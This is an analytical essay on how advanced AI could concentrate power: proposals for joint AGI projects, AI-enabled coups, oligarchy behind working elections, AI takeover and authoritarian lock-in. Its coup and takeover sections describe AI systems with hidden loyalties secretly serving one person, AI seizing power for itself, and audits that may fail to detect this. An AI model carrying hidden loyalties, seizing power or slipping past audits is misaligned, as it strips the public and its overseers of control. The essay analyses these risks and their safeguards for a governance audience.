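The nine founders have a combined population of about 760 million, less than a tenth of humanity. Forethought calls its choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. The United States would probably not give up enough power to join a global democracy, and pressing it to do so might lead it to build AGI alone.

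Forethought also argues that a global project might be more likely to become authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the armed forces run their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. The difference is large, but the survey was about national government, and a country's delegates may not share the average citizen's opinion. Since 31 percent is still a substantial minority, limiting membership to today's democracies is only partial protection against authoritarianism.

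A more controversial argument is that including everyone would add little, since most beings whose interests matter, such as animals, digital minds and people not yet born, would have no vote either way. But this is a poor reason to exclude people who could vote. Forethought also argues that going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is an increase of only one.

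This way of counting makes sense for moral diversity, because each extra person adds fewer new views, but much less sense if the aim is to give people a say over their own lives. Replacing a dictator with the nine founders would give about 760 million people a say, but including everyone else would add another seven billion or more. The strongest argument for the smaller group is therefore that it might be feasible.

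Equal votes would also have drawbacks in a global project. With one vote per country, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. Forethought therefore prefers fixed, weighted votes, although these could become very unfair if populations changed a lot.

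Countries outside the project would get some compensation if they followed its rules. They could use its AI, trade in AI products and share the 10 percent of equity. The project would divide half of that equity equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 percent. The eight smaller founders would average 1.9 percent each, though they would have to pay for theirs. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, but no outsider could enforce that promise after the project had built superintelligence.

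### Shares instead of treaties

Bostrom doubts governments would have time to set up a new organisation. In his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. Anyone in the world, including rival governments, could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

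Wide ownership of AI companies could start quickly because company law and stock markets already exist. It would also give powerful people a reason to protect the companies. For example, American politicians with shares might oppose a seizure, and foreign investors might be less keen to sabotage the companies or race against them.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that the model is fairer than a national project. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. An American project in which all Americans had equal shares would score about 0.96 worldwide. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

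The result reverses if concentration is measured by the share that the top 1 percent holds. If all Americans had equal shares, the best-off 1 percent of humanity would hold about 24 percent of the total. The richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and ownership of company shares is even more concentrated. Open investment would therefore include more countries but probably give more to the richest people. Taxes could redistribute the profits from their shares, but not the control that comes with them.

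Control could be even less equal than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote and a share in the most powerful class carries 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares belonged to that class and the rest were ordinary, the holders of that 1 percent would cast 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed too, but a company's founders have an obvious reason to keep the powerful shares.

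Critics doubted that foreign investors could trust the American government to leave such a valuable company alone. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy plenty of American assets, and that Washington's basic financial commitments may be more reliable than its other promises. However, a government that repays its debts in normal times might behave differently if control of superintelligence were at stake. The government can also pressure a company without seizing it, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

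Others objected to making founders and early investors extremely rich because they thought these people had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom would rather blame people for this than confiscate what they earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the very rich more, for example by taking an extra 10 percent of incomes above a trillion dollars, but rates close to 100 percent would defeat the purpose of the model.

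Some readers complained that the proposal was little more than the status quo and did nothing to stop a company or an AI from taking over the world. Bostrom agrees with the first point, but considers it an advantage because it makes the model easier to adopt. On the second, he answers that AI takeover is a danger under every model for developing AGI, and that under this one both the company and the host government could stop a risky system. A national project would have only one such check. The second check helps if the company and the government have different interests, but both might approve a dangerous system if they were desperate to stay ahead of China.

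Bostrom also accepts that the model does not suit people who want to halt AGI altogether, and he thinks successful alignment is more likely than a halt. The model is meant for the period before full superintelligence, so its success depends partly on whether shareholders would later accept a different system.

### One regulator or many?

Any of these projects would need rules, as do the companies and countries now developing AI separately. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international institutions to consider whether a single global body should regulate AI.

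A central body can have a lot of influence. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. Separate institutions may work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. It is also cheaper to attend one body's meetings than a dozen, which matters most to poor countries and charities.

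But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 percent. AI changes every few months, so an agreement that took that long might cover systems nobody used any more.

A single international body gives lobbyists a single target, although only rich companies and countries can afford to lobby many bodies at once. If the body fails, it may discourage governments from trying again or make it harder to create a better one. Strict rules may keep important countries from joining, but weak rules achieve little. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

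When several bodies cover the same issue, governments can choose whichever suits them. Rich countries moved rules on intellectual property into the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners against landmines obtained a ban by leaving a slow-moving forum and creating a new treaty. The freedom to change forums therefore helps anyone with enough support to set up or take over another one, whatever their aims.

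Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of a central body matter more than centralisation itself. A flexible institution with a manageable task could be an improvement, but a bad one that governments could not replace would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected regulation to stay fragmented for the time being, and it has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when hopes of consistent worldwide rules gave way to separate national ones.

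Governments could also centralise control over only some parts of AI. One international body could plausibly oversee the training of the most powerful models, because few developers can do it and it requires huge numbers of chips. National regulators could still handle AI in medicine, cars and schools. Cihon and colleagues suggest computing hardware and high-risk uses as possible tasks for a central body, and the training limit in MacAskill's draft treaty is another example of this partial approach.

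### Steps towards joint control in 2026

Britain's planned "Manchester Compact" would create common rules without common ownership. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
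- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Independent checks would give outsiders some influence over AI companies, but the announcement does not specify who could stop a project that failed the checks. It also proposes no shared computing power or joint votes on what an AI may do. The compact is therefore closer to the climate agreements than to Intelsat.

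Company leaders have also been more open to shared limits than to shared ownership. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei expressed conditional support for a pause in which separate companies would all slow down together. Forethought has proposed that, once AI passes certain thresholds, the United States should pause frontier development for a month and bring countries together to draft treaties on the intelligence explosion. A month is very little time for a treaty, so governments would have to do most of the work beforehand.

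The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes the Manchester Compact more inclusive than a coalition of nine democracies. But the G20 also includes governments that do not answer to voters. Burnham says that elected governments should shape the future of AI, but the compact's central principle is only that humans must stay in control, which a dictator with an obedient AI could satisfy.

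## What kinds of non-democratic rule could AI produce, and by what routes?

Keeping humans in control of AI prevents AI itself from ruling, but a president, a ruling party, a company or a few rich people could still use obedient AI to govern people who cannot remove them. Each would probably gain power in a different way, and different people would be in a position to stop each one.

| Possible ruler | How it might gain power | Who could stop it |
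|---|---|---|
| **Head of government** | Fills the army and civil service with AI that obeys one person, then ignores courts or elections | Judges, legislators, officers and officials |
| **Party-state** | Already rules one country, and overtakes the democracies in AI | Other countries |
| **Company or its chief** | Sells the state AI with hidden loyalties, or keeps the most powerful AI for itself | The company's own government |
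| **Wealthy few** | Use money and control over information to decide what elected politicians do | Voters, if they can see what is happening |
| **AI system** | Seizes power, or gradually receives it from people who later cannot take it back | Developers, and anyone who can still switch it off |

These types can overlap. A president may need a company's AI, and the company may need the president's protection, so the two might take power together.

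### Why rulers have needed other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, a ruler can do very little. Large projects need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

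Officials often resist orders quietly by delaying, leaking or failing to cooperate, and they get away with it because politicians cannot see everything they do. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that AI is eroding this freedom, which helps protect democracy. States collect more and more data on their officials, and AI can combine records from separate systems to identify those a leader considers disloyal.

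Dictators also face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general who can win wars can also lead a coup, so dictators tend to prefer loyal people to able ones, and their states work badly. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how dictators might use AI to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that one advantage is that the police will not search their homes. AI presenters will also never interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

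The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and a Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. Most of these jobs probably have little to do with preventing a coup. Which jobs AI takes over matters more than how many, because an official who certifies election results or commands a barracks is more important to preventing a coup than one who renews driving licences.

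A coup might not require replacing many soldiers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed it had already won. A small automated force might do the same if its owner also controlled the news. Armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly, which Hadshar finds more worrying than reassuring. The delay might give people time to notice the danger, but Hadshar's concern is that a slow organisation gets little practice at vetting AI and might suddenly rush to adopt it if a rival pulled ahead.

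Gunitsky doubts that dictators can stop depending on people altogether. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler cannot judge whether they are doing it honestly. The engineers could decide which threats the ruler hears about, or delay a warning until a challenger had won. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who eventually sold the throne to the highest bidder. Depending on engineers is a real weakness for a dictator, but it protects the public less than depending on many soldiers and officials did, because fewer people are in a position to refuse orders. Even the engineers would lose their leverage if AI learned to maintain itself.

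### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Davidson and his co-authors focus on AI that surpasses top human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

**AI that is openly loyal to a leader.** A head of state could push for military AI that puts the leader's orders above the law. Armed forces would have good reasons to resist this, but competition with other countries might lead them to deploy autonomous weapons before adequate safeguards were ready. Even without military AI, loyal AI in the civil service could help a leader watch opponents, censor critics and spread propaganda until the leader was strong enough to ignore the constitution.

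An AI system could have **hidden loyalties**, appearing to serve the public while secretly serving one person. These loyalties could spread further than those of a human spy, who is one employee among many, because a whole AI workforce can descend from a few compromised systems. If AI also designs its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their staff with AI that obeys them, because no employees would be left to notice or object.

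**Exclusive access to powerful AI.** A few senior people in a company or government might have access to AI capabilities that nobody else has. They could use these to plan, persuade, hack and develop weapons, building up power until they could stage a coup.

These factors can reinforce each other. Outsiders would find a hidden loyalty much harder to detect if one company's AI were far better than everyone else's. Hadshar points out that an army might then have to rely on the company's own systems to check the AI it supplies.

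The main reason for doubt is that democracies sometimes slide toward dictatorship but rarely get all the way there, and mature democracies almost never have coups. But in the past, plotters needed many people's help, and most soldiers and officials in a mature democracy would have refused. The historical record is much weaker evidence about a world in which plotters need hardly anyone. How reassuring it is depends on how many of the people who could stop a coup still have their jobs when AI becomes capable of helping with one.

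*AI-enabled coups* mostly discusses seizing a single country. In a post about the report with the same title, Davidson and his co-authors suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI. The new ruler would still have to overcome other nuclear powers, so a successful coup in Washington would not by itself create a singleton.

### What could prevent it?

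Most of the proposed safeguards would restore some of the obstacles that AI removes.

| Risk factor | Proposed safeguards | How they might fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Open loyalty to a leader** | Rules for how governments may use AI, and AI trained to follow the law | The leader changes the law or decides how to interpret it |
| **Hidden loyalties** | Audits of models, better security inside AI companies, and several independent suppliers | The AI is too advanced for the auditors to understand |
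| **Exclusive access** | Sharing the best AI with legislators, auditors and other trusted groups | Wider access makes theft or misuse more likely |

An army that buys its AI from several suppliers is less likely to have all of it compromised, but more likely to have some of it compromised. Relying on several AI systems to check each other has the same drawback. If one battalion can seize a country, even one dishonest supplier out of three is a serious problem. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the honest systems would fight back, or at least raise the alarm.

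Hadshar also favours stronger protection for whistleblowers, more openness about what AI can do and how its owners use it, and data centres in democracies outside the United States. Qureshi, who interviewed her, highlights the idea of giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature with its own advanced systems could check what the executive told it. Nagawa would update the laws that protect civil servants, which date from before leaders could search through so much data about their staff.

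Some safeguards could backfire. Closer government supervision of companies, like a government takeover, might only move the danger to officials. Talking about power grabs may also give ambitious people ideas, or convince them that they must act before someone else does. Hadshar therefore prefers measures that are hard for a power-seeker to exploit, such as audits and transparency. Audits can also reveal AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

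### Concentration behind working elections

Hadshar thinks that coups are a serious danger but that Davidson gives too little weight to slower processes. She expects wealth, and people's ability to understand what is happening, to matter a great deal even if nobody openly seizes power.

In the future she imagines for the United States, elections continue and nobody loses the vote. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI advisers that favour the companies that made them. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete over how much money the state will hand out, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. Voters can remove the politicians but not the people who make the important decisions, so this is non-democratic rule even though the elections are real.

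*Extreme power concentration* uses a fictional scenario to show how a company might reach this position. In 2029 the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The president later tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict disaster if the merger is blocked, and the president's proposal fails. By 2035 the company's executives control nearly everything the other council members read, and they could take over openly but don't need to.

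Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hadshar compares a government funded by AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less reason to please its citizens. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it has strong institutions, or perhaps because it depends on oil less than some other oil-rich countries do. Hadshar estimates that oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. If almost all revenue eventually comes from AI, we could learn little from Norway's experience about what would happen.

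Examples from a few countries cannot show which explanation is right. The order of events may matter too, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and today's democracies will already be democracies when the AI revenue arrives. Hadshar accepts this as a reason for optimism. She also expects some redistribution of the new wealth but worries that poor countries would get little of it. She thinks even generous benefits would do little to protect people's freedom, because people who live on them cannot threaten to strike.

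In a more extreme version, one country or company outgrows everyone else. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It would produce 99 percent of world output after about 24 years. A company that started with 1 percent would need about 40 years at the same rates. If their output doubled every year, the country would need about 9 years and the company about 14. Throughout, either would have to stop others from copying its technology, and the company would also need its government not to interfere. Outgrowing the world therefore seems plausible only after a very large intelligence explosion, as Hadshar herself says.

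Secrecy, fast change and biased AI advice could all keep people from noticing such trends in time to stop them. Hadshar considers this the least studied part of the problem. Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, so many should oppose it if they understand what is happening. Her forecast is gloomier than that of someone who trusts checks and balances, mainly because she is less sure that people will understand.

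### How likely are the different routes?

On 26 November 2026, nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article for Forethought's newsletter, put the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

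- an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI;
- the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company.

Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can notice the growing threat and is strong enough to end it. This reason would not apply if the government were the company's partner, so the 8 percent presumably excludes such partnerships.

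The numbers, which nonplus gives as wide ranges, combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a forecast into parts can reveal inconsistencies but doesn't make up for a lack of evidence about the parts. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total.

The 23 percent is conditional on superintelligence this century and solved alignment. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of both would get an overall probability of about 12 percent from these scenarios. The threshold of 25 people is also very strict, since it excludes a party elite of several hundred and many versions of Hadshar's oligarchy. The chance that AI leads to some kind of non-democratic rule should therefore be higher than the chance that it leads to this kind.

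The largest routes also depend on different facts. China's shortage of computing power makes it harder for an autocracy to take the lead soon, but the forecast covers the rest of the century, and in that time the shortage might end or the United States might stop being a democracy. The partnership between a leader and a company, who already work together, requires only that both see an advantage in it. It doesn't depend on a foreign victory or on a company strong enough to defy the state.

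### What disputes in 2026 show about states and companies

Several events in 2026 showed that the US government can still overrule American companies, so they are not yet rivals to the state. In June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models off for every customer, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

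In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

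Armies and the private companies that supply their AI can both appeal to the danger of a coup. An army that relies on a company's AI has reason to worry about whom the AI will obey, and a company chief who can decide what soldiers may do has power that no voter granted. But officers and officials have historically protected democracy by refusing certain orders. If AI takes over their work, a supplier that refuses to allow mass surveillance may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Elected legislators could settle the matter better than either side by writing limits on the AI's use into law for every supplier.

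These cases support the view that a company would struggle to seize power against its government's wishes, but they are less reassuring about heads of government. A state that can punish a company for refusing to cooperate can also pressure it into a partnership, and other companies will have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

The government has also chosen not to use some of its power. On 29 September, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose penalties. The government had forced one company to withdraw its models in June, yet in September it let the whole industry regulate itself. Its power over the companies is considerable but depends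 on what officials want at the time, which makes it a poor substitute for rules that bind both the government and the companies.

American companies may also gain power over foreign governments, because most autocracies cannot build the best AI and will have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle, for instance, will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans. Gunitsky concludes that the US government would have partial control over the AI systems that guard a Gulf monarchy.

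### Rule by an AI system

An AI could become the ruler by taking power or by receiving it. An AI takeover closely resembles a coup, since in both cases people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In a coup a small group controls the AI and becomes the ruler, whereas in an AI takeover the AI is misaligned and seeks power for itself. Davidson has argued that a takeover by one person might be worse than a takeover by AI.

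Because an AI takeover and a human coup carried out with AI are similar, some measures, such as audits, help against both. Would-be dictators also have a reason for caution, because an AI strong enough to overthrow a government might turn on the person who gave the order. Better alignment would remove that deterrent, so it could raise the risk of a human coup while lowering the risk of an AI takeover, though this does not make alignment undesirable.

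People might also hand power to AI voluntarily. In November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will let superintelligent AI make its decisions, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

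Amodei distinguishes between an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and one that governs society. A driverless car routinely makes life-or-death decisions, but it does not rule anyone, because its passengers choose the destination and governments can take it off the road. The distinction is sound for single tasks but harder to apply to many at once. If AI agents set budgets, award contracts and draft laws, each agent may only be completing a task, while the people in charge gradually lose the knowledge and staff they would need to do the work themselves. This is a form of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

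Delegating decisions to AI is compatible with democracy as long as voters can reverse the delegation in practice as well as in law. The case for delegating is strongest if AI makes better decisions than people do. An impartial AI judge, for example, might be fairer than a tired or corrupt human one. But good decisions do not make a ruler accountable, and people can't be sure that the AI will keep deciding well once they can no longer overrule it. The United Arab Emirates' plan to give AI agents half of its federal operations is an early case to watch, although voters there cannot remove the government that made the plan.

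### Could AI make rulers more accountable?

The same technology could help people control their governments. *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (Schneier, 2026) lists several uses that already have real-world examples. AI can make it easier to run for office, help legislators write laws while relying less on lobbyists, speed up courts, and help people organise and reach agreement. Some of these uses would directly counter the problems Hadshar describes. For example, a legislator with a good AI adviser needs a company's experts less.

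AI can also help people check what politicians say and do. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to look into political questions became better informed and better at telling true claims from false ones, but only about as much as people who used ordinary internet searches. The result is evidence against the fear that AI inevitably misleads voters, but it does not show that AI makes them harder to fool than a search engine does. AI may be more useful for work that hardly anyone has time to do. For example, in 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, examines the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes suspicious ones.

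Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI in authoritarian countries lets leaders repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. Who benefits more probably depends on who controls the AI. For Page's hopeful scenario to happen, AI must serve the individual user, and companies must have little central influence over what it tells people. An AI adviser that subtly favours its maker would be worse than no adviser, because people would trust it.

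Exposing wrongdoing also helps only if someone can act on it. Rosie can flag a false expense claim, but a court has to punish it or voters have to care. In a country where judges, journalists and voters still have power, AI could make them much more effective. But if AI has already replaced the people a ruler depended on, citizens might know exactly what their government is doing and still be unable to change it.

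## Would AI make authoritarian rule last longer?

The typical authoritarian regime since the Second World War lasted about 14 years, although another often took its place. How much AI would prolong such regimes depends on what has brought them down and how many of those causes AI could remove.

### How autocracies have ended

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) presents data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, about which group can supply leaders and who influences policy. By this definition Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925: the monarchy, and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979. Most regimes belong to one of four types, depending on who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces.

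| Type | Who is in control | How long it lasts | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalist** | One leader, whom neither a party nor the army can restrain | Median of about 8 years | By force in more than 80% of cases |
| **Military** | A group of officers who can restrain the leader | Median of about 8 years; about 13% fail each year | Without force |
| **Dominant-party** | A ruling party | Typically two decades or more | By force in more than 60% of cases |
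| **Monarchy** | A royal family | Typically two decades or more; about 2% fail each year | By force |

Force here means a coup, an uprising, a rebellion or an invasion. The other regimes ended when they lost an election or when insiders changed the rules.

Autocracy can continue after a leader or a regime is replaced. About 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. AI might therefore keep a dictator in office for life without helping the regime survive the dictator's death, or it might help successive regimes control the same population.

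If a regime has the same chance of collapsing every year, its average lifetime is 1 divided by that chance. Military regimes, with a yearly chance of 13 percent, would last about 8 years on average, and monarchies, with 2 percent, would last 50. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate.

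Suppose a regime starts with a 5 percent risk of ending each year. Coups and splits in the elite together contribute 2 percentage points, and protest, succession and outside pressure (including war) contribute 1 point each. Suppose AI then removes these causes one by one.

| Causes that remain | Yearly chance of collapse | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5% | 20 years |
| Protest, succession and outside pressure | 3% | 33 years |
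| Succession and outside pressure | 2% | 50 years |
| Outside pressure | 1% | 100 years |
| A tenth of the outside pressure | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The numbers are made up, but they show how much a dictatorship's lifespan depends on the last cause. AI could make a dictatorship last five times as long and still leave it far from permanent. In reality the causes are also connected, so removing one could weaken others. For example, a succession crisis can split the elite, and officers may stage a coup because crowds are already in the streets.

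### Coups, protests and wars

AI could probably help authoritarian rulers most by preventing coups and splits in the elite, because it could watch officers and officials or do their jobs. But if AI let a leader rule without the party leaders and generals who can restrain him, the regime would become personalist, historically one of the shortest-lived types. Personalist regimes are presumably short-lived partly because they have no strong party or army to carry on after the leader, so AI would also have to keep the regime going once the leader was gone.

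AI could also affect what follows a regime's collapse. Geddes and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of regimes that ended without force gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended by force. Military rulers often negotiate their departure. Personalist dictators have more to fear, since 69 percent faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders in party regimes. If AI convinced rulers that they could stay in power, fewer might negotiate, and the regimes that fell anyway might fall more violently. The figures do not prove that force prevents democracy, because countries where rulers negotiate may differ in other ways.

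Protest is harder to predict because people often wait to see what others do. Suppose one person in a group of ten will protest alone, a second will join once one other person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the police arrest the first person in advance, nobody protests. Surveillance that reliably finds the few people willing to go first could therefore prevent very large protests with only a few arrests, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. But this protection is fragile, because all ten may turn out if the police miss the first person.

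War has been an important cause of the fall of autocracies, and it ended both Hitler's regime and the Khmer Rouge's. AI cannot protect every autocracy from foreign enemies, because its military value depends on what AI those enemies have. An autocracy that led in AI would be safer from invasion, and one that fell behind would be in more danger unless it had nuclear weapons or a strong ally. China, the autocracy best placed to lead, has perhaps a seventh of the computing power of the United States.

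### Successors who stop believing

Even a dictator who survives coups, protests and wars eventually dies. Rush's *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* describes a cycle in personal dictatorships in which stable rule is followed by a succession crisis, which ends in either a resolution or the collapse of the system. The crisis affects politics long before it happens, because everyone knows it will come. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and the Communist Party ruled for another 27 years.

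In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main obstacle to permanent totalitarianism. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state.

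Caplan points out, in extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's regime lost a war, and the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed their rule. Caplan asks whether their short duration was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck. If it was luck, a future regime could learn from its predecessors' mistakes.

Caplan argues that, to last, a totalitarian state needs new leaders who are as committed as the old ones. It could keep them committed by isolating them from the rest of the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. If it lets them learn from abroad, they see that freer countries do better, and they lose faith. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation were only half-hearted communists. He thinks Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have murdered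 a few million people and stayed in power.

A world state would not face this dilemma. Its rulers could isolate their successors completely, because no rival could get ahead and the successors would have no freer country to compare with their own. Caplan therefore fears movement towards world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession. In Econlib (2008), he warns that people who want a world government to handle global catastrophic risks could bring about something worse.

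Caplan's examples are better evidence about totalitarianism than about authoritarian rule in general. China became much less totalitarian after Mao, but the Communist Party still governs it, and the relaxation may have helped the party survive. North Korea is a different kind of counterexample, because the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years next to a rich democracy, and Kim Jong Un stayed committed to the system even though he reportedly went to school in Switzerland. Weak leadership is also too easy an explanation for a collapse, since we tend to call leaders weak once their regime has fallen.

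AI could make succession easier by helping a ruler judge which potential heirs were sincere, or delay it by speeding up medical research that extended the ruler's life. If AI did most of the country's science, the regime would also need fewer well-travelled experts, which would weaken Caplan's dilemma.

The dilemma might then return in a new form, because AI models learn from text, and censoring that text could make them worse. So far the effect seems small, and a model that avoids topics such as Tiananmen Square can evidently still write excellent software. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", yet China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best American ones in December 2026.

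Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1 percent. These estimates are closer than they look, since 5 percent over ten centuries is about half a percent per century. Both are mostly guesswork. The 80,000 Hours figure assumes that a dictator who tries to make their rule permanent, and has the technology to do it, would still fail 95 percent of the time. 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so its estimate would be too low if people relied on it and did nothing.

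### Could AI preserve a regime's values?

AI might also replace a dictator's heir. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI control of the army and the surveillance system and tells it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. If Mao had left such an AI in charge of China, Deng Xiaoping could not have introduced his reforms, however many party members supported them.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that lock-in is feasible. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years.

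Their argument starts with how values can be stored. A written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters meant, and later generations reinterpret it. An AI system, or a digital copy of a person's mind, could hold values in much more detail. Computers can also keep many copies of those values and correct errors by comparing them. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted between checks, a majority vote among three copies reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03 percent, and a vote among nine reduces it to about one in 80 million.

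The institution must then apply the stored values to situations that nobody foresaw. It could start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation, ask for a decision and shut the copy down. Each copy starts from the same state, so the mind does not drift over the centuries as a line of human judges would.

AI systems with the same goals would do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They would not grow old or need to train a new generation that might think differently. They could check one another for faults and replace any system that had changed. Copies in many places would let the regime survive a natural disaster.

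Lock-in requires a regime that can give AI exactly the goals it wants and that nobody else is strong enough to overthrow. The people who set it up must also want it to be permanent and agree on what to preserve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is technically feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely.

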